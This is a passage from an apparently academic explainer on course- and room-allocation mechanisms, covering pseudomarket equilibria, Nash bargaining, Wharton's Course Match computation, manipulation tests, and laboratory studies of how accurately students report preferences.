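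People stay within their budgets at these prices. One object is free and no weight is negative, so weight minus price is at least zero for everything a person might receive. Since the weights in a person's lottery average one, the prices average at most one. The algorithm then raises all prices by 7.55%, so nobody spends more than 1.0755 tokens.

The other half of the guarantee comes from the shape of the weights. Any lottery that would improve a person's utility by more than 0.0755 contains so much weight that it costs more than one token. Liu, Tao and Yan reduced this claim to an inequality in three variables and verified it by computer with rigorous error bounds.

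With this error, a participant whose values run from 0 to 1 may overspend by up to 0.0755 tokens, and their lottery may be worth up to 0.0755 less than the best one they could afford with one token. If that best lottery is worth 0.5, they get one worth at least about 0.42.

The error also limits envy. Another person's lottery costs at most 1.0755 tokens, so a participant could have bought about 93% of it and filled the remaining probability with the free object. So nobody values another person's lottery more than 0.15 above their own. No other assignment can raise everyone's utility by more than 0.15, because at least one person's new lottery would cost no more than the current average.

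These limits do little to protect people with poor prospects. If 14 people want one room and nothing else, an equal share gives each person a chance of about 0.071, but the guarantee would still allow one of them to have no chance.

### Maximising the product of utilities

The same search becomes a much older method, Nash bargaining, if a person's weight for an object is its value to them divided by the utility of their whole lottery. An assignment with the highest total weight, under weights calculated from that assignment, then maximises the product of everyone's utilities. Here utilities are measured from zero, not from an equal chance of every object as they were earlier.

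Hosseini and Vazirani, in *Nash-Bargaining-Based Models for Matching Markets* (2021), proposed Nash bargaining as a substitute for pseudomarkets because it is much easier to compute. Maximising the product of people's gains in utility is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of those gains. This is a convex program, so an algorithm that keeps improving the assignment can't get stuck at an inferior one. Their software solved markets with several thousand people and objects in minutes on a PC. Panageas, Tröbst and Vazirani, in *Time-Efficient Algorithms for Nash-Bargaining-Based Matching Market Models* (2021), added simple algorithms with proven bounds on running time.

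The Nash bargaining outcome is efficient, because making someone better off and nobody worse off would increase the product. Everyone's utility is also uniquely determined, so the institution doesn't have to choose between equilibria that favour different people. In the three-person market above, Nash bargaining selects the equilibrium with utilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. When people use only the values 0 and 1, an institution can find an HZ equilibrium by Nash bargaining, according to a result by Aziz and Brown that Tröbst and Vazirani cite.

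With more values, Nash bargaining can leave people envious, but Tröbst and Vazirani proved that nobody values another person's lottery at more than twice their own. Suppose someone valued another person's lottery at three times their own. If the two swapped 1% of their lotteries, the first person's utility would rise by 2% and the other's would fall by at most 1%. The product of utilities would rise, so it could not have been at its maximum. The same argument works for any factor above two.

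Someone who values their own lottery at 0.4 may therefore value another person's at 0.8. Random serial dictatorship is less efficient but fairer by this measure, because its worst-case factor is about 1.41.

The envy arises, for example, when person 1 wants only A, person 2 values A at 1 and B at 0.5, and person 3 wants only C. If person 1 has a chance x of getting A, person 2 gets A with probability 1 − x and B otherwise, which is worth 1 − x/2. The product x(1 − x/2) is highest at x = 1. Person 1 therefore gets A for certain and person 2 gets B, so person 2, who values A twice as much as B, envies person 1.

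| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility under Nash bargaining | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Utility in an HZ equilibrium (A costs 2, B and C are free) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

In the pseudomarket, persons 1 and 2 have equal claims on A because they have equal budgets. Prices could support the Nash outcome only if person 1's budget were at least twice person 2's. Nash bargaining in effect gives more purchasing power to people who have no good second choice. Some institutions might want that, but they would rely on what people say about their second choices.

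They also lose a simple way to explain the outcome. A university that uses a pseudomarket can show a disappointed student the price list and the budget everyone had. With Nash bargaining, it can say only that the outcome maximized the product of all the students' utilities.

Person 2 also has a reason to lie. By claiming to want only A, they would get half of A and could fill the rest with B, raising their utility from 0.5 to 0.75. Tröbst and Vazirani proved that no lie can more than double a person's utility. But unlike in the Hylland–Zeckhauser market, the incentive to lie doesn't shrink as the market grows. With a thousand people of each kind, one person who told the same lie would be almost certain to get A and would nearly double their utility.

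The Nash bargaining outcome can also change when a constant is added to all of one person's values. Tröbst and Vazirani describe a market with one bad room, where one person reports a value of 2 for each good room and 1 for the bad one, while everyone else values them at 1 and 0. That person has the same preferences over lotteries as everyone else, yet gets the bad room for certain. An institution can prevent this by subtracting each person's lowest value from all their values, but this wouldn't change the example with A, B and C, where everyone's lowest value is already zero.

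When people already own something, the institution can set each person's zero at the value of what they have and maximise the product of everyone's gains. Nobody then ends up worse off, as long as everyone can gain something. *One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* (2020) shows that this version always has an exact solution in rational numbers when each person assigns only two different values to the items.

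For a college that wants full numerical reports, Nash bargaining seems the most practical of these methods if students are unlikely to understate the value of their second choices. If students instead report only which options are acceptable, the college loses detail but keeps equal budgets and exact prices.

| Method | Report | Running time | Efficiency | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium, two values | Acceptable or not | Fast | Exact, for the values reported | None |
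| Exact equilibrium, two rates | Two rates, and a breakpoint for each object | Fast | Exact | None |
| Exact equilibrium, few kinds | A value for each object | Fast only in theory | Exact | None |
| Splitting people into copies | A value for each object | Fast | No assignment raises everyone's utility by more than about 0.37 | At most about 0.37 |
| Weights that depend on the lottery | A value for each object | Fast | No assignment raises everyone's utility by more than about 0.15 | At most about 0.15 |
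| Nash bargaining | A value for each object, with a meaningful zero | Fast; minutes for several thousand people | Exact | Up to a factor of about two |

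## Computer runs on course data: speed, clearing error and manipulation

The software that computes an A-CEEI for schools searches for course prices by guided trial and error. It sets a price for every course, then solves an integer program for each student to find the schedule that student would buy. Each course has a variable that is 1 if the student takes it and 0 if not, and the solution is the combination with the highest reported value that fits the student's budget, timetable and course limit. The software then compares the demand for each course with the seats available and changes the prices, usually raising those of overfull courses and lowering those of underfilled ones.

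This can stall at prices where every small change makes the clearing error worse. In 2010 Othman, Tuomas Sandholm and Budish therefore used tabu search, which can move to prices with a larger error. Each step considers two kinds of change. One adjusts all prices at once, each in proportion to the course's excess demand. The other adjusts only one or a few prices, raising an overfull course's price just enough to lose one student or dropping an underfilled course's price to zero. The search discards changes that lead to demands it has already tried, then takes the one with the smallest error from the rest. After five steps without improvement, it starts again from random prices. On small simulated markets the errors were below Budish's theoretical bound.

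### The three stages of Course Match

Wharton has about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a term, far more than those simulated markets had. Budish and colleagues estimated that a full run would need about 500 searches of about 100 steps each, with about 50 price lists compared at each step. Each price list requires solving one integer program per student, so a full run would require solving 4.25 billion of them, which would take seven weeks at a thousandth of a second each.

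They spread the work over several rented servers, each running its own searches. Sixteen servers did sixteen times as much work as one. When all the servers worked on the same search, communication between them limited the gain to a factor of 3.8.

The run for spring 2014 used seven servers for 48 hours and tried two million price lists. Each server's best prices had a clearing error between 7 and 13, compared with a theoretical bound of about 37. More than 95% of the searches reached their best prices only by passing through worse ones.

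Wharton couldn't use these results directly, because some courses exceeded their maximum capacity. Course Match therefore adds two stages to the search.

The second stage removes the excess by raising the price of the most overfull course until at least half of the excess students choose something else, then repeating this with whichever course is now the most overfull. Students who leave one course may overfill another, but prices only go up, so the process must end. Removing one student at a time was too slow, and removing the whole excess at once pushed prices too high.

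The third stage fills seats that the higher prices have left empty. It goes through the students in order, adds 10% to each budget, and finds each student the best schedule they can now afford from the courses they already hold and those with empty seats. Second-year students go first, and within each year, those who drew the smallest random budgets go first as compensation.

The server whose solution Wharton chose produced these figures:

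| | Seats over or under | Value of empty seats, as a share of all seats |
|---|---|---|
| After the price search | 42 | 0.54% |
| After removing the excess | 86 | 1.13% |
| After filling empty seats | 13 | 0.02% |

Late changes to the course list then forced a shorter rerun, which left 0.07% of the value unused. When Budish and colleagues reran the same term's data in early 2016, Amazon's servers were faster, the search covered about 60% more price lists, and only three seats were left over. So the size of the error depended partly on how much computing the school paid for.

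Both added stages weaken some of A-CEEI's guarantees. After the second stage, every student still gets their best affordable schedule at common prices, so the limit on envy still holds. But popular courses now have empty seats, and the clearing error may exceed Budish's bound. The maximin-share guarantee may also fail, because its proof needs the total price of all the seats to be at most slightly above the students' combined budgets.

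In the third stage, students no longer have nearly equal budgets or choose from a common menu. A student early in the order may get a seat that a classmate with a larger budget wanted but couldn't afford. For second-year students, envy is still limited to one course. Their random budget differences are at most 1.6%, so even with the extra 10%, nobody can spend more than about 12% above a classmate's original budget. This is within the gap of just over 14% that the earlier proof allows for schedules of up to eight courses.

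The third stage's effect on incentives is less clear. Budish and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the mechanism remains strategy-proof in the large. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, which two of them co-wrote, describes this as not known. The stage changed the schedules of only 9% of students in spring 2014, so the practical effect is probably small.

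Budish and colleagues also tried to avoid the extra stages by making the search penalize each seat over capacity five times as heavily as each empty seat. To their surprise, this produced more seats over capacity. They suspect that the search has to pass through assignments with overfull courses to reach good ones, and that the heavier penalty prevented this.

### Reaching zero error by adjusting budgets

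*Practical algorithms*, by Budish, Ruiquan Gao, Othman, Aviad Rubinstein and Qianfan Zhang, replaced all three stages with a single search. The search returns to the simplest rule, changing every price at once in proportion to excess demand, even when this temporarily increases the error. Mixing in changes to single prices had worked better in the 2010 tests, but those tests used random data and counted steps instead of minutes. On real data, mixing in single-price changes slowed the search.

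The bigger improvement came from adjusting budgets as well as prices. Suppose a course has ten seats and costs 1.020 tokens. Nine students buy it, and three more would buy it but have budgets just below that price. Lowering the price by one step lets in all three, so the course goes from one student short to two over. Raising one of the three budgets by a thousandth of a token fills the last seat.

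In the main tests, each student drew a base budget between 1.01 and 1.03 tokens, and the program could move it by up to 0.01 in either direction. At given prices, a student with a budget in that range would buy one of at most 11 schedules. Another integer program picks one of these schedules for each student to minimize the total error. If any error remains, the program adjusts the prices in response and repeats the process. The idea comes from the last step of Budish's existence proof.

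With data from a law school with about 500 students and 125 classes, the new algorithm reached zero error in less than a minute, while the earlier commercial search had not reached it after four hours. The largest data sets came from a business school with several thousand students and around a thousand classes. A laptop can now solve these in under an hour, whereas the older process took a group of cloud servers about a day.

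The program reached zero error on every data set the researchers tried, although no theorem guarantees this. All the data came from Cognomos, which sells the software and has Budish and Othman as founding directors. Independent researchers can't easily repeat the tests because the data are private.

Total reported utility was 0.1% to 11% higher than under the older method in 10 of 12 data sets, and slightly lower in the other two. This comparison left out Course Match's third stage, which fills most of the empty seats, so it probably overstates the improvement.

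A wider range of budgets makes the search easier. With no limit on the range, the school could use random serial dictatorship, which takes almost no computing. Even the small 4% range in these tests weakens the maximin-share guarantee. With 500 students, budgets could total as much as 520 tokens, so a student can count only on the worst of 520 schedules made from all the seats, instead of the worst of 501 in Budish's theorem. The one-course limit on envy is unaffected.

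### Looking for lies that pay

A program that adjusts budgets in response to students' reports gives students a new reason to lie, because a false report might raise their budget. The 2023 algorithm therefore ranks students by their base budgets, which they can't influence, and requires the outcome to be envy-free but for tie-breaking, meaning that no student may prefer all or part of a lower-ranked student's schedule to their own. Ordinary A-CEEI meets this condition automatically.

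The condition makes the mechanism strategy-proof in the large, but the proof requires far more students than possible reports, and no school has nearly that many. Fifty courses taken five at a time make about 2.1 million schedules, and in theory a report can rank them in any order.

The researchers therefore used a computer to look for ways that students at three business schools could gain by lying about how much they valued courses. The program treated each student's actual report as truthful. It tried raising or lowering the value of each course by factors from 2 to 16,000, kept the change that helped the student most on average over five random draws, and repeated this until no change helped. It then tested each promising lie on up to 100 draws and, if the gain was statistically significant, on 100 more.

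They repeated the search, once assuming that the liar knows every other report but not the random budgets, and once assuming that the liar knows only what kinds of students attend the school. For comparison, they ran the same search on Harvard Business School's draft, in which students take turns choosing one course at a time. The table gives the number of profitable lies, with the average gain in utility in brackets.

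| School, and what the liar knows | No condition | Ordinary condition | Stronger condition | Harvard's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small school, other reports | 1 (0.04%) | 0 | 1 (0.04%) | 66 (8.0%) |
| Small school, kinds of students | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 (9.0%) |
| Ivy League school, other reports | 21 (13.5%) | 15 (8.5%) | 1 (0.02%) | 107 (23.5%) |
| Ivy League school, kinds of students | 20 (7.4%) | 11 (4.7%) | 0 | 117 (20.7%) |
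| Third school, other reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 (26.3%) |
| Third school, kinds of students | 1 (0.7%) | 0 | 0 | 64 (21.6%) |

The lies at the Ivy League school surprised the researchers, who had studied the algorithm for over a year without predicting them. They simplified the computer's findings into one example of how a lie could work under the ordinary condition.

Alice and Bob both want the last seat in a popular computing course. Alice also wants independent study, which is free and unlimited, and prefers it to computing. Bob's second choice is a cheap economics course that is already full. If Bob misses the computing seat, he buys economics and overfills it. The program can avoid that error by setting Bob's budget above Alice's, even if Alice drew the larger base budget. The ordinary condition permits this because Alice has independent study and so doesn't envy Bob.

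If Alice claims to prefer computing to independent study, she appears to envy Bob whenever he gets the computing seat. The program then can't give him the seat when she ranks higher. She loses nothing by lying, because she can always have independent study as well.

The stronger condition removes the reason for this lie by adding every free course to the lower-ranked student's schedule before checking for envy. Alice actually prefers computing plus independent study to independent study alone, so the condition protects her without her having to lie. At the Ivy League school, the stronger condition cut the number of lies that helped the student telling them from 15 to 1 when that student knew the other reports, and from 11 to 0 otherwise. The remaining lie gained the student only 0.02%.

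A student can still gain from another kind of lie. If she wants only the computing seat, she can claim that a low-priced, full course is her second choice. The program may then give her the computing seat to avoid overfilling the other course. The search found hardly any such gains on the real data.

These results are good evidence that simple lies rarely help the student who tells them, but more complicated lies might. With only five draws, the search may also have missed some lies that help. On the other hand, the program could test a lie by rerunning the whole market, which no student can do. The older price search was too slow for the same test, so the results don't show whether the new algorithm is harder to manipulate than the one it replaced.

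### Comparisons with other methods

Business schools can give all students in a year the same priority, but undergraduate colleges often favour seniors or students in a particular department. Kornbluth and Kushnir (2024), in *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets*, combined A-CEEI with the priority cutoffs that He and colleagues had used for lotteries. A single number for each course can encode both the cutoff group and that group's price, so Budish's bound on the clearing error stays the same.

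They tested the method with spring 2018 enrolment records for 6,023 students and 756 courses at a private American university. In the comparison method, which resembled what many universities do, students chose whole schedules in order of seniority, with random order within each year and some seats reserved for particular groups.

Under the pseudomarket, almost 500 fewer students, or 8% of all students, envied someone with no higher priority than their own in any course. No student's envy went beyond a single course, compared with 3% under the old method. Most students after their first year liked both outcomes equally, but in each year group the share who preferred the pseudomarket was 5 to 9 percentage points larger than the share who preferred the old method. Among first-year students, 0.9% more preferred the old method, because older students took an average of 135 more seats.

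Kornbluth and Kushnir didn't have students' rankings, so these gains depend on preferences estimated from the courses students ended up in and from characteristics of the students and courses. If students could take at most k courses, the pseudomarket could overfill a course by up to k − 1 students, which may account for part of the improvement. The comparison method also had an advantage, because Kornbluth and Kushnir calculated the best possible number of reserved seats for it.

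The workshop paper *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms*, by Navarrete Díaz, Cousins and colleagues, reports another test, though without A-CEEI. It used the real Fall 2024 computer science schedule of 98 courses at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and 100 randomly generated populations of 2,454 students each. Each student either wants a course or doesn't, and the value of a student's schedule is the number of wanted courses in it.

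They favoured a method called Yankee Swap, in which the student holding the fewest wanted courses chooses next. That student may take a seat from another student, provided the other student can replace it, if necessary by taking one from a third student who can also replace theirs. They compared Yankee Swap with Round Robin, in which students take turns choosing one course; an integer program that maximises the total number of wanted courses assigned; and the university's own method, in which students choose whole schedules one after another.

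| | Wanted courses per student | Students with none | Students who envy someone | Students whose envy exceeds one course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yankee Swap | 3.01 | 0 | 489 | 0 |
| Round Robin | 3.01 | 0 | 1,203 | 70 |
| Integer program | 3.01 | 121 | 1,880 | 1,306 |
| University's method | 2.82 | 861 | 1,135 | 1,057 |

The integer program matches Yankee Swap's average but leaves 121 students with nothing, so the average is a poor measure of fairness. But the simulated students picked their courses at random from broad categories, which spread demand more evenly than at a school with a few star professors and made the problem easier for every method.

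Bissias, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms*, a later paper with the same title, replaced these students with ones modelled on 700 usable survey responses. They tested only the same four methods, and noted that neither Course Match nor large-scale data on its performance was publicly available. These tests therefore can't show whether Yankee Swap does better than A-CEEI.

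Bissias and colleagues also found that the maximin share is of little use at a large university. Most students want so few of the courses that, if one of them divided all the seats into one schedule per student, at least one schedule would contain nothing that student wanted. The student's maximin share is then zero, and any allocation satisfies it. The same would apply to A-CEEI's version of the maximin guarantee, so A-CEEI's limit on envy gives students there more protection.

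### Why the hardness proofs don't stop the software

Othman and colleagues proved that finding an A-CEEI within Budish's bound on clearing error is PPAD-complete, yet a laptop can now find one with no clearing error on course data. The two results are compatible because the proof concerns worst-case markets, in which groups of students act as logic gates, and real students' preferences don't have that structure.

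Schools collect simple reports, in which a schedule's value is mostly the sum of its courses' values. *Practical algorithms* includes a proof that the problem remains PPAD-complete for such reports once the school adds timetable clashes and course requirements. The speed must therefore come from the particular preferences and timetables of real schools, not from the simplicity of the reports. The researchers suggest that demand may respond to prices in a much simpler way than the worst cases allow, but they have no theorem that predicts whether a given school's market will be easy to solve. Running times varied greatly between the schools they tested.

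All the runs on business and law school data also treat students' reports as their true preferences. A 5% gain from lying therefore means 5% of the value that the student's report assigns to a schedule. If students had already misreported their preferences, strategically or by mistake, the runs would measure the gain using the wrong values.

Mistakes are likely because students usually don't rank schedules directly. They may rate each course as "favorite", "great", "good" or "fair", and a hand-tuned formula turns the ratings into numbers. If those numbers misrepresent what a student wants, the program may give the student the wrong schedule and still report a clearing error of zero.

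## Reporting preferences over bundles, and laboratory tests of accuracy

A student who takes five of 25 courses has 53,130 possible schedules. In theory, A-CEEI needs a complete ranking of them, because nobody knows in advance which ones the student will be able to afford. At ten seconds per schedule, judging them all would take about 148 hours. Wharton lists up to 350 courses, and a list of 350 contains more than 42 billion sets of five, although timetable clashes rule some out.

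In *Can “Complex” Market Designs Make it from Theory to Practice?*, Budish listed this reporting burden as one reason to doubt that anyone could run the mechanism. He contrasted the mechanism with deferred acceptance, in which applicants apply to institutions in order of preference and each institution provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants. Deferred acceptance is so simple that the medical profession was using it about fifteen years before David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published it.

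A shorter report could give one number for each course and one adjustment for each pair of courses that are worth more or less together than apart. With 25 courses there are 300 pairs, so the report needs at most 325 numbers. With 350 courses the maximum is 61,425, but a student can leave nearly all of them at zero. The report is shorter because it leaves out any effects on value that depend on three or more courses together.

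An even shorter report leaves out the pairs. Bissias and colleagues asked students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst only about individual courses, to spare them the mental effort of judging bundles. About 30% of the students gave usable responses. Another 109 students gave their year of study but left the preferences blank, so even a simple form can produce missing data. However, *Bayesian Optimization-based Combinatorial Assignment* (2022) points out that a mechanism can be much more efficient if people can say how much they value combinations.

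### Why no questionnaire is short for everyone

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, showed that a school can't always avoid long reports by asking well-chosen questions one at a time and skipping schedules that earlier answers ruled out. In their setting, people can compensate one another with money, so an efficient division is one with the highest total value. A full report on L different items contains 2^L − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty bundle, which is more than a billion for 30 items. They proved that any procedure guaranteed to find an efficient division between two people must, in the worst case, convey at least as much information as one person's full report.

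The proof uses pairs of people, say Ann and Ben, where Ben's value for any bundle equals what Ann would lose by giving it up if she owned everything. Every division of the items between them then has the same total value.

Take two possible sets of values for Ann, v and w, each paired with a Ben whose values match it. Suppose the conversation is identical in both cases and gives Ann bundle S. Each person's answers depend only on their own values, so the conversation would also be the same if Ann had values v and Ben's values matched w, or the reverse. Giving Ann S must therefore be efficient in both mixed cases. Efficiency in the first case means that v minus w is at least as large for S as for any other bundle, and in the second that it is no larger. The difference is therefore the same for every bundle. An empty bundle is worth zero under both v and w, so v and w are identical. Since two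 different sets of values can't produce the same conversation, the conversation must reveal Ann's values in full.

The argument assumes that both people answer honestly, so the burden doesn't come from preventing lies. Accepting an approximately efficient allocation doesn't necessarily remove it. Two people can always guarantee half of the highest possible total value by giving everything to whoever values the whole collection more, but guaranteeing any larger fraction may require more than 155 million yes-or-no answers for 30 items. Nisan and Segal also found that exact efficiency can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of items, even if each extra item is worth less the more a person already has. Under a stricter condition, a separate price for each item is enough and the burden becomes manageable, but that condition excludes complements.

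The theorem applies only indirectly to course allocation. Students can't pay one another, A-CEEI doesn't maximise total value, and a limit of five courses makes the number of schedules grow as the fifth power of the number of courses instead of exponentially. But the theorem is still a good reason to expect a short form to work only for students whose preferences have some simple structure.

### The Wharton form

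The form developed for Wharton uses course values and pairwise adjustments. Students give their favourite course 100 and value the others relative to it. If vⱼ is the value of course j and aⱼₖ is the adjustment for taking j and k together, the value of a schedule S is

v(S) = Σⱼ vⱼ + Σⱼₖ aⱼₖ,

where the first sum covers the courses in S and the second covers the pairs of courses in S.

Suppose a student values negotiation at 100, corporate finance at 80, marketing at 65, statistics at 50 and entrepreneurship at 40. These add up to 335. The student adds 20 for taking corporate finance with statistics, because each helps with the other, and subtracts 30 for taking negotiation with entrepreneurship, because both involve large group projects. The schedule is therefore worth 325. If the student replaces entrepreneurship with an operations course worth 25, the total rises to 340, because the penalty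 disappears.

Adding these reports to each student's integer program takes just one extra yes-or-no variable for each adjusted pair. The variable equals 1 only if the student takes both courses.

Students can't use the form to report a preference that depends on three courses at once. Suppose a student is happy with any two of three evening classes but would find all three exhausting. All three pairwise adjustments must then be zero, which leaves no way to penalise taking all three classes, so the program might assign the student all of them.

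Substitutes cause a similar problem. Suppose three finance courses cover the same material, so that each is worth 60 alone and a second or third adds nothing. An adjustment of −60 for each pair makes any two worth 60, but it makes all three worth 180 − 180 = 0 instead of 60. This error does less harm, since the student has little reason to take all three.

Even without such interactions, the reported values have to be roughly right. A-CEEI uses only the ranking of schedules, but that ranking depends on the gaps between course values. Suppose a student reports values of 100, 70, 60 and 20 for courses A, B, C and D. B and C total 130 and A and D total 120, so the program ranks B and C higher. If D is really worth 40 to the student, A and D are worth 140 and the program's ranking of the two pairs is wrong, even though the student ranked the four courses correctly.

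### An experiment with real preferences

Budish and colleagues warned that inaccurate reports could lead the mechanism to solve the "wrong" problem. In *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, Budish and Kessler (2022) tested how much this matters.

*Experiments On Matching Markets* (Hakimov and Kübler, 2019) explains that experimenters often create preferences by paying participants different amounts for different outcomes. A participant might earn $16 for a place at one school and $9 for a place at another. The experimenter then knows everyone's true preferences and can see who misreports them. But because participants are given their values, this method can test whether they understand the rules but not whether they can put numbers on their own tastes.

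Budish and Kessler used students' own preferences instead. They brought 132 Wharton MBA students into a laboratory in eight sessions of 14 to 19 people. Each session was a separate market for seats in 25 Wharton courses, and each student needed a schedule of five. The students reported their preferences on a prototype of the form, and the computer used the reports to find an A-CEEI. They also bid for the same courses in a laboratory version of Wharton's existing auction, where they spent a budget of points over several rounds. Each student therefore received two schedules, one from each mechanism.

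The students then chose between pairs of complete schedules and said how strongly they preferred their choice. These choices served three purposes:

- A choice between a student's two schedules tested which mechanism had served that student better.
- Choices between a student's own schedule and classmates' schedules from the same mechanism tested for envy.
- All the choices could be checked against the form, because the student's numbers implied which schedule they should prefer.

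This design assumes that people can compare two schedules more reliably than they can value 25 courses. That seems reasonable, since the comparison requires no numbers and the student can see both schedules in full. But a student can also misjudge a comparison or click carelessly, so a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, and some of the measured errors may be mistakes in the choices.

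### How often the reports were wrong

In about 16% of 1,662 comparisons, the student chose the schedule with the lower value according to their own report. Random reports would have contradicted the students' choices half the time. Contradictions were more common when the two schedules had similar reported values, but they also occurred when the values were further apart. The median gap in reported value among the contradictions was about 13%.

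Students entered only about one adjustment each on average, out of 300 possible pairs. Some probably had no strong complements or substitutes among the courses they wanted. Others may not have thought of the relevant pairs, or may not have found it worth the effort to enter them. Whatever the reason, the program treated their courses almost as if the values added up.

Wrong course values were another source of error. Students found it easier to report which of two courses they liked better than to report how much more they liked it. The size of that gap matters when comparing A and D with B and C in the earlier example, because the right answer depends on whether the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D. The ranking of the courses is enough to compare A and C with B and D, because A ranks above B and C ranks above D.

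### Accurate enough for what?

Whether a school should use A-CEEI depends on how much reporting errors reduce the value of students' schedules, not only on the 16% error rate. Suppose a student would value their schedule at 300 under the auction and at 340 under A-CEEI with perfect reports. If reporting errors lower the A-CEEI value by 25, A-CEEI is still better by 15. If they lower it by 50, the auction is better. The auction also has errors, because students must guess course prices and may waste points on bids that are too high or too low. Budish and Kessler therefore asked whether students reported "accurately enough" for A-CEEI to keep its advantage, and they used students' choices between the two schedules to find out.

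A-CEEI did slightly better than the auction. Of the 98 students who showed a clear preference between different schedules, 56 chose the one from A-CEEI and 42 the one from the auction. If students had chosen by tossing a coin, A-CEEI would have done at least this well about 9% of the time. The results by session are stronger evidence. A majority preferred A-CEEI in six sessions, and the other two were tied. Leaving out the ties, six wins out of six would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The session results also deserve some weight because students in the same market compete for the same seats, so their outcomes aren't independent.

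The share of students who preferred some classmate's schedule to their own also fell, from about 40% under the auction to about 30% under A-CEEI. That is still a lot of envy for a mechanism designed to limit it. If the reports had been perfect, students could have envied only classmates with larger budgets, and the budgets were nearly equal. Reporting errors probably caused much of the remaining envy, since a student who undervalued a course in their report may see it in a classmate's schedule and realise that it was within their own budget.

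So the errors took away a meaningful part of A-CEEI's benefits, but it still outperformed Wharton's auction. The auction was a fairly weak competitor because it had known incentive problems and left many students dissatisfied. The experiment doesn't show whether A-CEEI would also outperform a method that requires less detailed reports, such as Harvard Business School's draft.

In questionnaires, students said that A-CEEI required less strategic thinking than the auction. Women liked it less than men did. No theory of the mechanism predicts this difference, and a school that looked only at the schedules could have missed it.

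### How far the result extends

The laboratory students' answers affected neither the courses they took nor their pay. They might have spent more time on the form if it had determined their real schedules. But a real form at Wharton covers hundreds of courses instead of 25, and students may know little about most of them. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

The participants had already used the auction in practice, while A-CEEI was new to them. This probably worked against A-CEEI, because experience can reduce mistakes. The participants also all came from one business school, where students are used to assigning numbers to things.

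The markets were small for a mechanism whose guarantees improve with size. With 25 courses and five per student, Budish's bound on the clearing error is about 7.9, while the market fills only about 80 places. Small markets also give each student more influence over prices. A participant would have struggled to exploit that influence without knowing the other reports, so most of the contradictions were more likely mistakes than deliberate lies.

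### Other experiments

Another experiment with token money concerned how business schools interpret students' bids. In many bidding systems, a bid serves both as a measure of how much a student wants a course and as the student's priority for it, and these two uses can conflict. Suppose a student prefers course A to course B, can't take both because they clash, and expects B to require a much higher bid. The student bids 250 points for A and 750 for B. A registrar who fills the highest bids first will enroll the student in B, even if 250 points would have been enough for A.

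*A Field Experiment on Course Bidding at Business Schools* (Krishna and Ünver, 2005) compared such a system with a version of deferred acceptance at the University of Michigan Business School in spring 2004. In this version, students rank the courses separately and their bids serve only as priorities. The student in the example would apply for A first and keep the seat. The results suggested that the change could greatly improve efficiency, and *Improving the Efficiency of Course Bidding at Business Schools* (Krishna and Unver, 2008) added laboratory studies. This work supports separating preferences from bids, as A-CEEI does, but it provides less evidence about bundles, because a ranking of individual courses doesn't show which ones a student wants together.

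People can behave differently under two methods with the same theoretical incentives. *Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms* reports a laboratory comparison of random serial dictatorship with top trading cycles. In top trading cycles, everyone starts with a random object, and the mechanism carries out trades along closed loops of people who each want the next person's object. Both methods are strategy-proof, and standard theory predicts an optimal result from each. Random serial dictatorship did better in the laboratory because more participants reported truthfully. Participants with very high or very low ability to reason through hypothetical cases generally reported truthfully, so truthfulness didn't simply rise or fall with reasoning ability.

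Evidence on the Hylland–Zeckhauser market's reports is harder to find. The five mechanisms that Hakimov and Kübler describe as the most common in the literature all use rankings. Budish and Kessler found that students struggle with the gaps between values, which is discouraging for a market that depends on those gaps. But their students used numbers to weigh courses within a definite schedule. In a Hylland–Zeckhauser report, people state what chance of a favourite room would be as good as having their second choice for certain, which they might find easier or harder.

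## Simulated students: machine learning and language models as aids to reporting

Budish and Kessler assumed that students can choose between two schedules more reliably than they can put numbers on 25 courses. Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, proposed using such choices to repair the numbers. Their mechanism, Machine Learning-powered Course Match (MLCM), adds a round of questions to Wharton's Course Match:

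1. Each student fills in the usual form, with a value for each course and adjustments for pairs.
2. A computer uses the form to train a separate model for each student, which predicts the value of any schedule.
3. The computer works out provisional course prices from these predictions.
4. Each student answers questions of the form "Do you prefer this schedule or that one?", and the computer retrains the student's model on the answers.
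5. The computer runs A-CEEI again, with the trained models in place of the forms.

Students can answer as many questions as they like. For those who decline altogether, the mechanism uses the original form.

### One student's questions

Soumalias and colleagues give an example with four courses. A and B cost 0.6 tokens each, C and D cost 0.3 each, and the student has one token, so the student can afford any pair except A and B. The student's value for a schedule is the sum of the values of its courses, but the student reports all four values slightly wrong.

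| | A | B | C | D | Best affordable pair by these values | True value of that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | A and C | 135 |
| Form | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | B and D | 110 |
| Model after one question | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | A and D | 125 |
| Model after two questions | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | A and C | 135 |

By the values on the form, the two best affordable pairs are B and D (122) and A and D (120). The program prompts the student to compare them. The student prefers A and D, so retraining raises the value of A and lowers that of B. The highest-valued pair not yet compared is now A and C, so the program prompts the student to compare it with A and D. The student prefers A and C, and retraining raises the value of C and lowers that of D. The model now ranks the student's best affordable pair first. Three of its four values are still wrong, but A-CEEI uses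 only the ranking of schedules.

The program keeps a sorted list of the schedules a student has compared. It asks the student to compare each new schedule with the one in the middle of the list, then with the middle of whichever half remains, until it finds the new schedule's place. One answer can therefore settle several comparisons. In simulations, 25 questions settled 56 pairs on average, and 32 when the program always asked the student to compare the new schedule with their favourite so far.

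The full mechanism replaces the four numbers with a small neural network, which can represent interactions among three or more courses. Students can't enter these interactions on the form. Adding a course never lowers the value the network gives a schedule, because students can drop courses they don't want. If a student leaves a course blank, the program initially values it at half the lowest value the student reported, whereas Course Match treats it as worthless.

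### Testing the questions on simulated students

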